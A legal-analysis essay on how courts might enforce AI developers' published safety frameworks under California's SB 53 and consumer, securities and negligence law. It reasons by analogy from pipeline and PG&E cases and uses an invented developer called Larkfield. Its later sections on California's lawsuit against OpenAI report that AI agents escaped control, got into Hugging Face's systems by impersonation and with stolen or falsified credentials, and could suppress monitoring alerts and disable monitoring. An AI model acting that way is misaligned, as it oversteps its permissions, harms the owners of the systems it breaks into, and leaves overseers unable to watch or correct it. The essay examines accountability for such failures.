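SB 53 contains no such defence, and an AI developer might need one. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model that Larkfield, the invented developer, has already released. Larkfield has a safer replacement ready, but the cyber clause in its framework requires 200 hours of attacks by outside experts before release, with no exception. Larkfield would have to leave the flawed model in use, withdraw it, or break its framework. A developer could avoid this by writing an emergency exception into its framework, limited in the way the British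 one is.

### A duty to consider

In March 2013, ExxonMobil's Pegasus pipeline ruptured near Mayflower, Arkansas, and spilled several thousand barrels of crude oil. Federal rules required the company to have an integrity management programme, a written plan for inspecting its pipelines and repairing weak points. Under those rules, an operator "must consider" risk factors such as seam type and leak history when scheduling inspections. If the company found that a section of older pipe like that used in the Pegasus was susceptible to seam failure, it also had to use an inspection method that could assess the seam.

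ExxonMobil had found that the section was not susceptible to seam failure, even though eleven seams had failed when it tested the line with high-pressure water in 2005 and 2006. It had followed a decision tree in the Baker Report, a guide that the federal pipeline regulator had commissioned. Under the tree, susceptibility depends on whether past failures came from metal fatigue or a certain kind of corrosion. An outside metallurgist found neither, and ExxonMobil reached the same conclusion in several later reviews. It also hired one of the report's authors to help apply the method.

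After the spill, the regulator cited ExxonMobil for nine violations and fined it about $2.6 million. The regulator argued that the company could not reasonably have considered so many seam failures and still concluded that the pipe was not susceptible to them.

ExxonMobil challenged six of the nine findings, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out five of them. Judge Elrod (2017), in *ExxonMobil Pipeline Company v. United States Department of Transportation*, held that a duty to consider requires a careful, informed process carried out in good faith, but not any particular conclusion. ExxonMobil had complied because it had studied the failures repeatedly and in depth, and the spill did not prove otherwise. Elrod added that the regulator could have required a particular result by writing a rule that any such pipe counts as susceptible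 once a seam fails.

The Fifth Circuit went further in *Florida Gas Transmission Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (May 2026). A gas pipeline in Florida had burst in 2020 and burned more than an acre of land. The regulator fined the owner partly for inspecting the line in 2019 with a tool less sensitive to certain seam defects. The judges found no proof that a seam had failed before the inspection, which left only a general duty to consider threats. Under the ExxonMobil ruling, the company could not be fined under that duty for failing to reach a particular outcome.

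The regulator argued that the earlier case was different because ExxonMobil had a formal and sophisticated process for weighing risks. The judges replied that Florida Gas had one too, which they found unsurprising because its parent was one of the country's largest pipeline companies. This is a weak reason, because large companies can have poor processes. The judges also noted that Florida Gas had defeated a related charge at its hearing before the regulator. Still, a court that infers a good process from a company's size might give a leading AI developer the benefit of the doubt without looking closely at its records.

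These rulings would make many AI commitments hard to enforce. If OpenAI were legally required to have its advisory group review test results using "holistic judgment", an outsider could prove a breach by showing that the group ignored the results or never met, but not by showing only that it made a bad decision.

ExxonMobil's position resembled OpenAI's in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Each company said a stricter requirement applied only under a certain condition (susceptible pipe for ExxonMobil, long-range autonomy for OpenAI) and that its own analysis had found the condition absent. But ExxonMobil had used a published method that its regulator endorsed, while OpenAI had no robust test of autonomy. Even a court that accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework could therefore doubt whether it had assessed autonomy well enough. If the critics are right that the requirement applied regardless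 of autonomy, a careful assessment would be no defence.

### A test that nobody had run

ExxonMobil lost on the sixth finding, the closest of these to a developer breaking its own framework. The company's written plan required staff to answer a set of questions in a risk assessment program. One question was whether someone had successfully run a crack-detection tool through the pipe and scheduled the repairs. In 2011 ExxonMobil answered yes, although nobody had run the tool. The company later explained that it had expected to run it soon. The inspection was delayed by about two years, and nobody corrected the answer.

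ExxonMobil argued that the false answer made no difference because the tool did not detect the defect when the company finally ran it shortly before the spill. Elrod still upheld the violation because the company had not followed its written procedure. She also held that ExxonMobil had forfeited its challenge by not explaining it properly, so the ruling is less authoritative than if the company had argued the point fully.

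The argument did help ExxonMobil with the penalty. The regulator had fined it $783,300 for this violation, partly because it found that the false answer had helped cause the spill. The contractor analysing the data could not find the defect even after learning that the pipe had failed, so Elrod concluded that an earlier inspection would not have prevented the accident. She sent the penalty back to the regulator for reconsideration.

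A court could treat SB 53 the same way, since the law bases the size of the penalty on severity but does not require harm for a breach. Suppose Larkfield's staff record the red-teaming as complete because they expect the experts to finish next week. If the experts never finish, Larkfield has broken its clause, even if the experts would have found nothing. The fine might be smaller, but Larkfield would still have to pay one.

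The pipeline law also counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation, a rule that SB 53 seems to lack. If California had the same rule and a court applied it to every day that Larkfield kept the model on sale, forty days would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $40 million. But the pipeline law also caps the total penalty for a related series of violations, and that cap was $2 million when Elrod was writing.

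### Proof from the company's own files

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. Six years later, a federal jury convicted the company of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation. Prosecutors had to prove that PG&E had broken the safety rules knowingly and willfully, a much stricter standard than the one in SB 53.

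Most of PG&E's convictions concerned its handling of pipes that had carried too much pressure. In *Opening Statement*, the prosecutor, Hoffman (2016), told jurors that pressure above a pipe's recent maximum could make an old manufacturing defect unstable, so the rules required the company to treat the pipe as high risk and test its strength after any excess. She said they would see an email in which an employee recounted a regulator's warning that "one pound over is one pound too much".

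Hoffman said PG&E ignored increases of up to 10% to avoid the more expensive tests. She said the company had listed the excesses in spreadsheets, and that one pipe had gone more than 10% over without getting the right test. Another group of charges concerned the database PG&E used for safety decisions, which employees had repeatedly warned by email was full of errors. Hoffman's opening statement gave only one side's account, but the jury convicted on all the charges about untested pipes and on the charge of failing to gather and use the right data.

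According to KQED (2016), the defence argued that PG&E's engineers faced a confusing mass of federal rules and had not intended to break them. Emails from before the explosion could counter this argument by showing what employees understood at the time. Hoffman also told the jury that PG&E had lobbied over the wording of the rules, which would make it harder for the company to convince people that it didn't know what they meant.

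The jury acquitted PG&E of failing to keep records of leak repairs and pressure tests. Juries don't give reasons, but this one may have thought that a missing record shows that something went wrong, not that anybody intended it, whereas a spreadsheet of excess pressures shows that the company knew about them. A court applying SB 53 would not have to find intent, so gaps in a developer's records might count for more.

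The obstruction charge was about which policy had been in force. PG&E first gave investigators the policy it used for manufacturing defects, then wrote that it had sent an unapproved draft by mistake. But the company had operated under that policy from 2009 to April 2011, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*. A dated archive of policies would have made PG&E's claim easy to check. AI developers have internal procedures as well as published frameworks, and a reviewer may need to know which of them staff were following.

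PG&E's policy was evidence against the company because federal rules were stricter. SB 53 sets no such rules. An AI developer whose published framework tolerated results up to 10% over a threshold would have complied even if it ignored a 9% excess. The PG&E case is a useful precedent only where a developer publishes a strict limit and its staff privately apply a looser one.

According to midpage's *United States v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co* (2016), an automated summary of a pretrial ruling, the judge excluded testimony that the violations had caused the explosion. He also ruled that the duty to keep certain records lasts as long as the pipe is in service, so prosecutors could use evidence of old gaps in the records that the company had never filled. If a developer promised to keep test records for as long as a model is in use, a court might similarly treat a missing record as a continuing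 breach.

In November 2016 the judge refused to overturn the convictions (Salvatore 2016, *PG&E Can't Escape Conviction In Pipeline Explosion*). PG&E paid a fine of $3 million, or $500,000 for each of the six convictions, which was small for a company of its size. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million, but *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast* (Courthouse News) reports that they cut the maximum to $6 million a week before the verdict, without explanation.

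The rest of PG&E's sentence was probably more useful to the public. The judge put the company on probation for five years under an outside monitor, according to a probation officer's court filing (Hutchings, 2019). He also made it spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, according to the Justice Department. In April 2019 the court extended the monitor's work to PG&E's plan for preventing wildfires and trimming trees near power lines. *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) changed the conditions again a year later. Probation therefore let the court have someone check, years after the explosion, whether the company was following a different safety plan. SB 53's penalty clause, by contrast, provides only for a fine.

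### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When a rule was unclear, American courts traditionally gave some weight to the enforcing agency's reading. Wilkey did this in 1976, when he relied partly on the Interior Department's mine safety board. In the ExxonMobil case, the regulator asked for the same treatment under Auer deference, under which courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rule. Elrod refused because she thought "consider" was clear. Judge James Graves, who agreed with most of the result, thought the word was ambiguous and that the majority had made up its own definition.

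All three judges agreed that the regulator had not given fair notice. A company can be fined only if, acting in good faith, it could have used the rules and the regulator's public statements to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the regulator expected. The regulator had endorsed the Baker Report for years and never warned companies against its decision tree. Elrod held that ExxonMobil could rely on the tree because the report called it "the means" of deciding whether a pipe is susceptible, even though another passage in the report said that a pipe counts as susceptible once a seam fails.

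In the Florida Gas case, the regulator lost on fair notice because it charged the company under the wrong rule. It fined the company for missing pressure records under a provision that describes how to calculate a pipe's maximum pressure and does not mention records. A neighbouring provision did require records, but the regulator hadn't charged the company with breaking it. A state attorney general should therefore identify the exact sentence of a framework that the developer broke. A charge based on a promise to run a test may fail if only the test's log is missing.

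These cases do not settle whether an AI developer can claim it lacked fair notice of what its own framework required. The fair notice principle stops officials from surprising people with a new reading of the state's rules, but Larkfield wrote its framework and could have clarified it at any time. Courts in contract disputes often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, for much the same reason.

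Larkfield could respond that this would be a penalty rather than a contract dispute. The state would be punishing the company under a reading it might never have intended, and no customer was relying on the promise. If courts always chose the stricter reading, developers would have another reason to promise less.

A court would probably have little sympathy for a developer that claimed to be surprised by its own framework. But it might hesitate to fine the developer over a reading that nobody had suggested before the dispute. A reasonable compromise would be to ask what an informed reader would have understood from the framework, the developer's other statements and its past conduct. In OpenAI's case, the commentary from April 2025 would support the stricter reading.

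### Larkfield's clause in court

Suppose Larkfield's next model solves 23 of the 40 tasks in its cyber test. Outside experts attack the safeguards for 150 hours, and Larkfield releases the model with a warning to users. California's Attorney General sues under SB 53. The outcome depends on whether Larkfield's statutory framework contains the precise clause or the original vague one, which says Larkfield "may" test its most advanced models and will take "appropriate action where necessary".

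| Question for the court | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Does SB 53 make it binding? | Yes, but there is little in it to bind Larkfield | Yes |
| Does it require a result or a process? | At most a process of deciding what is appropriate | Mostly results, such as 200 hours of attacks before release |
| How much is ambiguous? | Almost every important word | A few points, such as what counts as a "new" model |
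| Whose judgement decides? | Larkfield's, if it acted in good faith | The test score and the outside experts |
| Likely result | Larkfield wins | Larkfield loses |

Under the vague clause, Larkfield would rely on the ExxonMobil ruling and produce a memo showing that its head of safety had studied the score and decided a warning was appropriate. The Attorney General could call this unreasonable, but the pipeline regulator made the same argument against ExxonMobil and lost. The state's case would be stronger if nobody at Larkfield had considered the result, because a promise to act "where necessary" presumably implies that someone will decide whether action is necessary. Larkfield could still answer that the clause doesn't specify who must decide or when.

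The precise clause leaves much less to argue about. A score of 20 makes the model cyber-capable, just as one seam failure would have made a pipe susceptible under the rule Elrod described. Larkfield promised 200 hours, and its invoices show 150. It could argue that the missing 50 hours would have found nothing, but judging by ExxonMobil's case, that would only reduce the fine.

Even this clause doesn't settle whether Larkfield must fix a flaw that only one expert rates as serious. If leaving such a flaw unfixed were the only alleged breach, Larkfield would have a respectable fair notice defence. The defence would be much weaker if Larkfield had treated one expert's rating as enough to require a fix in its previous model.

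Larkfield's alternative was a procedural clause that leaves the choice of tests to the head of safety. A court would probably defer to that choice as long as she made it carefully. But it would not defer to Larkfield on the factual questions of whether she recorded her reasons and whether she did so before seeing the results. The false answer in ExxonMobil's risk program was a factual failure of this kind.

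Developers that expect to keep their promises also have a selfish reason to word them precisely, because precise wording can protect them. Suppose Larkfield meets every part of the precise clause, and criminals then use the model to attack a bank. The Attorney General could not easily argue that Larkfield should have done more to comply, because the clause states what compliance required. A developer that had promised "appropriate" measures would have to defend its judgement after the attack. It might still win, as ExxonMobil did, but only after years of litigation.

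### Where mines and pipelines are a poor guide

Every company in these cases had an expert regulator. An inspector walked through Zeigler's mine, found the doors and could close the mine the same week. The government also had to approve the ventilation plan. In a later case about one section of a coal mine, a federal appeals court considered only whether the agency's refusal to approve a plan was arbitrary, and upheld the refusal, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Federal 7th Circuit Court*. In California, nobody can reject an AI framework before it takes effect, and no state inspectors visit developers.

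This makes enforcement easier to justify in one way and harder in another. Wilkey worried that officials would force terms on mine operators, and spent much of his opinion explaining why they couldn't. That worry hardly arises in California. But Wilkey could assume that officials had looked at the plan and thought it adequate, whereas a court that enforces an AI framework may be enforcing a document no official has assessed.

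The pipeline cases also depended on established engineering. ExxonMobil could point to a recognised method for judging old pipe and an expert who had helped to develop it. An AI developer that wants to show it considered a risk properly has no equivalent guide, and the tests it used may be obsolete within a year. A court might then defer to the developer because nobody else knows better, or might doubt that its process was careful. This is a difference of degree, because the pipeline guidance was not always clear either. The Baker Report contradicted itself, and Elrod relied partly on the word "the" to choose between two of its passages.

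The Fifth Circuit was reviewing penalties that an agency had already imposed, and asked whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. By contrast, no agency makes a finding first under SB 53, so the Attorney General would have to prove a breach in court. California courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit, and the Florida Gas ruling is unpublished, which limits its authority even within that circuit. A California judge could agree that a duty to consider is procedural and still demand more evidence of careful thought than the Fifth Circuit did.

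California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may lead to the first ruling on whether a developer followed its own safety framework. But the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court could decide the case without ruling on what counts as breaching a framework under SB 53.

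## Published frameworks as evidence of deception or negligence

A claimant can use a safety framework against the developer that wrote it even if no statute makes the framework binding. A state or a customer can argue that the developer misled the public about its practices, investors can argue that it misled them, and an injured person can argue that it was careless by its own standards. These claims matter most for voluntary frameworks and for people harmed by a model, who can't sue for the SB 53 penalty.

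| | Consumer protection | Securities fraud | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Public officials and, in many states, customers who lost money | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | An injured person to whom the developer owed a duty of care |
| What they must prove | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly. Investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | A duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure |
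| How specific the company's words must be | Specific enough for a reasonable customer to believe and act on | Specific enough for a reasonable investor to rely on | No minimum, but a precise rule is better evidence |
| Can a developer lose if it followed a weak framework? | Rarely, unless the practice itself was unfair | Rarely, if it described the framework accurately | Yes |

### Claims about a company's own practices

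The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead customers acting reasonably about something that could affect their decisions.

The hotel group Wyndham said in its online privacy policy that it protected guests' data with encryption and firewalls. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, leading to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that hotels had stored card numbers in readable text, used easily guessed passwords and lacked firewalls. A trial judge let the deception claim go ahead.

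Wyndham appealed only on the FTC's separate claim that its security was unfair to customers, and lost in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). The appeals court thought it inequitable for a company to attract customers with a privacy policy, spend too little on security to honour it, and keep the profits. Wyndham settled that year without paying a fine, but accepted twenty years of security obligations, including annual audits.

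The FTC could accuse Wyndham of deception without a law requiring firewalls, because Wyndham had said it used them. A state could make the same argument against an AI developer that describes a safeguard it doesn't have.

It is harder to base a deception claim on a promise than on a statement of fact. Larkfield, the invented developer, may have sincerely promised that "outside experts will test every cyber-capable model" and then run out of time. But the statement "Outside experts tested this model" in a system card is false if they didn't, so the card may be better evidence of deception than the framework. If Larkfield decides to stop using outside experts but leaves the promise on its website, however, it is misleading readers about its current policy.

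A developer can also break a commitment without deceiving anyone. xAI published the score that put Grok Code Fast 1 over xAI's own limit on dishonesty, so a customer who read the model card would have known. Publishing the score is a good defence to a charge of deception, though it would not excuse breaching a statutory framework.

Companies sometimes argue that statements about their ethics belong to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than commercial speech such as advertising. Nike made this argument after a campaigner accused it of lying about conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's press releases and letters were commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to customers and potential customers. Nike settled before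 any court decided whether the claims were false.

A California court would probably treat a published safety framework in a similar way, at least if the developer uses it to reassure customers. The claimant would still have to show that the statement mattered to them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care how its maker tests unreleased models, but a bank that lets the maker's AI agents into its network probably does.

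### Why a court order also has to be specific

Winning a deception or unfairness case doesn't help much if the resulting order can't be enforced. The FTC had this problem with LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

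In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, but found that the order did not require the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. He imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that LabMD's security programme needed another measure and LabMD's expert disagreed. Nothing in the order would settle the question, so the judge at that hearing would end up managing the company's security.

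An order to Larkfield to take "appropriate action" would fail for the same reason. A judge could much more easily order it to run all 40 tasks of its cyber test five times and keep the transcripts. A precise framework therefore helps the court both decide whether Larkfield's statements were true and word the remedy. But a court order is slower to revise than a framework, so Larkfield might have to keep running an obsolete test until a judge agreed to change it.

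After the ruling, the FTC began writing more detailed orders. In 2020 it said that its new data-security orders required specific safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, and a yearly certification by a senior executive.

### Safety statements to investors

Securities cases contain the most detailed rulings on how specific a statement about compliance must be to support a legal claim. Courts dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for anyone to treat as a promise or a fact.

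Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with applicable rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its code of ethics stressed integrity. In January 2016 the US government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans for serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the investors' lawsuit. It called the statements in the code of ethics "a textbook example" of puffery. It also found the compliance statements too generic to support the suit, and noted that Cigna had made them while warning how complicated the rules were.

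In 2014, the same court had allowed a lawsuit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar had told investors that it had pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and the investors alleged that it already knew the equipment was failing. An investor could reasonably conclude from such details that the company had pollution broadly under control.

AI frameworks contain both vague and specific language. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to Cigna's statements, while a claim that staff monitor every test around the clock would be closer to JinkoSolar's. But a framework is also partly a code of conduct, and courts are reluctant to treat a code as a guarantee. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California called Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics "inherently aspirational" and rejected a lawsuit that investors brought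 after the chief executive violated the code. A developer would probably cite that case, and a claimant would reply that a numerical threshold isn't aspirational.

#### BP's safety system

Explosions at a BP refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and over the following years BP told investors that it was improving its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks). A new management system for its operations was central to the effort. After the Deepwater Horizon rig, which a contractor owned, exploded in 2010, investors alleged that BP had presented the system as covering all its operations when it did not apply to contractor-owned rigs.

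The trial judge, Keith Ellison, dismissed part of the case but let the investors pursue claims over some of the statements about process safety, including those on the system's scope. Whether a system covers a particular rig is a factual question, unlike whether a company is "committed" to safety. An AI developer could make the same mistake by announcing that it monitors its models continuously when it monitors only the released ones.

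The investors argued that BP had hidden the true risk of an accident and should compensate them for the fall in its share price when the accident happened. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a class on this theory, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the risk. The court therefore couldn't assume that BP's statements had caused everyone's loss. A developer could therefore make a specific, false statement about safety and still pay its investors little.

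#### SolarWinds' security statement

The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers, reportedly Russian, had used the company's product to get into government and corporate networks. A "Security Statement" on the SolarWinds website described the company's practices for passwords, access controls and other matters. The SEC alleged that one password was "solarwinds123" and that the company gave many employees far more access than the statement implied.

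In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He held that general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts was puffery, and that its warnings to investors about cyberattacks were adequate. But he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed, mainly because of its assertions about access controls and passwords. It didn't matter that SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, because investors could read it too.

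This is probably the closest securities case to a dispute over an AI framework, since it concerned a voluntary, public document about the company's own safeguards. It also shows why internal records matter. To show that the statement was false and that the company's head of security knew it, the SEC relied on presentations and messages in which employees had described weak security.

But no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The SEC dropped the case permanently in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Engelmayer's ruling therefore helps show which statements a claimant can sue over, but not what evidence would be enough to win.

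#### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic has filed a registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the 10 November version, in which Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover.

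That warning describes a danger and does not cover whether Anthropic follows its safety policies. It would probably help the company if investors later complained that nobody had told them about the risk. But a warning can mislead if the danger has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on these grounds. Alphabet had told them its risks had not materially changed, although it knew a flaw had exposed users' data.

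Anthropic would take on more legal risk by describing its safety practices in a registration statement than on its website. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false, and usually without proving that they relied on it. If Larkfield wrote in such a document that it had followed its framework for every release, it could be liable for an honest mistake about one model if the mistake mattered to investors.

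### Company rules as evidence of care

Negligence is about conduct, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone believed the framework. Courts disagree about how a jury should use the framework as evidence.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's own safety rules for driving. An employer that writes a safety rule has presumably judged that its staff can follow it and still do their jobs. But breaking the rule does not prove negligence, because the jury may decide that the rule required more than ordinary care.

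Indiana's Supreme Court was more cautious in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge had told jurors that Wal-Mart's manual was evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. The court ordered a new trial because a company's opinion of ordinary care isn't the legal test, and a shop may have a strict rule on spills for other reasons, such as looking clean or protecting its stock.

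New York restricts the evidence further. Its highest court confirmed in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule cannot count as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

These courts don't want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. If a company's own rule always became the legal standard, the company with the strictest rules would be the easiest to sue. A developer that promised 200 hours of outside testing and did 150 could lose a lawsuit brought by an injured person, while a competitor that promised and did none could not be sued on the same ground.

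But that competitor could also be found negligent, because following a weak framework does not prove that a company took reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A jury could reach the same conclusion about AI developers, whatever their frameworks said.

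Suppose Larkfield promises to test a cyber-capable model's safeguards with 200 hours of attacks, but releases it after 150. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the family sues in California, the jury will probably see the clause containing that promise. Larkfield can argue that 200 hours was a deliberately generous target, and the family can answer that the company evidently thought it could manage 200 hours.

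Other developers' frameworks would be useful evidence. If most of them required at least 200 hours, Larkfield would struggle to present its promise as unusually ambitious. If no other developer promised more than 50, Larkfield's 150 hours might look careful.

The family would also have to show that the missing 50 hours mattered. That would be difficult if the criminals used a flaw that no expert had noticed, but much easier if an expert had reported the flaw before release and Larkfield hadn't fixed it. The framework could also help the family show that Larkfield foresaw the risk, since a developer that has published its plans for preventing cyberattacks can't credibly say it never foresaw one.

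A negligence claim is also a poor remedy for purely financial harm. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for lost income, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the gas company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic losses. If an AI agent disabled a shop's payment provider and the shop lost a week's sales, its claim might fail for the same reason.

### California's case against OpenAI

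California is now testing several of these ideas in its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under that law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to.

The table's first two columns follow the summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026). The third is an assessment of how OpenAI's own documents could help the state.

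| Claim | What the state alleges | Use of OpenAI's own documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practices | OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, and its agents got into other companies' systems by impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials | Statements to compare with what OpenAI did |
| Unfair practices | OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk | Evidence of which safeguards OpenAI itself thought necessary |
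| Public nuisance | The breaches obstructed the free use of property, and OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with a connected device | Evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger |

#### The statements Bonta calls misleading

In the complaint, the California Attorney General objects to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from causing damage outside. He also alleges that OpenAI told the public it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests. He writes that the company instead missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

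Some of these statements are easier to attack than others. Courts often dismiss descriptions such as "robust" monitoring as puffery. "Constant oversight", if OpenAI said that or something close to it, is more like JinkoSolar's claim about its 24-hour teams. The state could compare it with the monitoring logs from the attack. OpenAI might answer that automated systems recorded the agents throughout and that it never promised a person would be watching.

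OpenAI has a further defence because it disclosed in February, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that it reviewed the model's activity inside the company only afterwards. A careful reader would therefore not have expected it to catch an attack in progress. This defence is weaker if OpenAI gave broader assurances elsewhere, because few customers check a general statement against a technical passage in a system card.

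Headwaters Wire reported an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. Vinyas's list of claims does not include breaking a voluntary framework, but the state can use the alleged breach as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were false or that its conduct was unfair. It would then matter whether OpenAI had presented the monitoring as an existing practice or as a goal.

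#### Why SB 53 seems to be missing

Neither the list of statutes on the complaint's cover nor Vinyas's list of claims includes SB 53. Bonta could probably have tried to include it, since the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws.

Bonta may have had good reasons not to rely on SB 53. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework under that law, but the reported allegation about monitoring involves the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's penalty clause also provides only for a fine, and Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. With a deception claim, the state also doesn't have to establish which framework was binding.

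The fines could also be larger, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, or $5,000 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so known incidents as one violation, the maximum would be about $400,000, less than half the maximum for one breach of SB 53. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, the maximum would be about $88 million.

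California courts have accepted very high violation counts in deception cases. In 2020 a judge fined Johnson & Johnson about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, counting some 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the fine to $302 million. Most of those violations were copies of brochures and instructions, so the state might do better by counting how often OpenAI repeated a misleading statement than by counting the agents' actions.

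#### The nuisance claim and the remedy

Public nuisance traditionally covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads, but California courts have extended it to the promotion of lead paint by companies that knew it was dangerous. California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which he says go back nearly a decade, support this claim. His office's press release (2026), summarizing *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

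OpenAI could respond that the attack is over, so there is nothing left to abate. The state would presumably point to the later incidents. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Vinyas calls the injunction the state wants "somewhat underspecified". That could cause a problem like the one in LabMD, although that ruling would not bind a California court. The state could avoid the problem by asking for specific measures, such as having a person on duty during every test of a cyber-capable agent, and it could take some of these from OpenAI's own framework. A commenter on Vinyas's post doubts that the case will move fast enough to matter unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial.

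In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI points to the safeguards it has added since the attack. These are relevant to whether the court needs to order changes, but they don't rebut the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. OpenAI also argues that other labs have the same problem, but that doesn't rebut the charge either, unless OpenAI had told the public about the problem.

#### Other states' lawsuits

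Florida's Attorney General is also suing OpenAI, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more states announced separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Vinyas writes that most of these lawsuits treat the incidents with escaped agents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims. The other states' approach fits consumer protection law better, because a ChatGPT user is a customer who might have chosen differently. Hugging Face was attacked whether or not it had believed OpenAI's assurances, so for that harm California may have to rely more on its unfairness and nuisance claims.

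### Whether the risk of lawsuits discourages disclosure

A lawyer advising an AI company could easily conclude from these cases that it should publish less and use vaguer words. Cigna won with generic statements, while SolarWinds spent two years in court over specific ones. The US Supreme Court added a reason to publish less in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), when it held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can't sue over pure silence, only over statements that are false or that mislead because they leave something out.

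Bonta's use of OpenAI's October report adds to the worry. OpenAI publicly disclosed a serious weakness in its monitoring, and about a month later the state included that disclosure in a complaint. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of its violations, so staying silent would not have kept the company out of court.

Nike's response to *Kasky* is some evidence that the effect is real, though in Nike's case it did not last. After the ruling, the company decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the legal risk. It resumed reporting in 2005 and went further than before, naming more than 700 factories that made its products. By then it had settled the lawsuit and was still under pressure from campaigners and customers. AI developers may face less of this pressure, because few of their customers read safety frameworks.

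SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory, so a large developer that fears lawsuits can't respond by publishing nothing. It can still write vaguely, though, and withdraw documents it publishes voluntarily. OpenAI could make its Preparedness Framework an internal policy and keep only the statutory one public. Reviewers would then lose the promise that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about.

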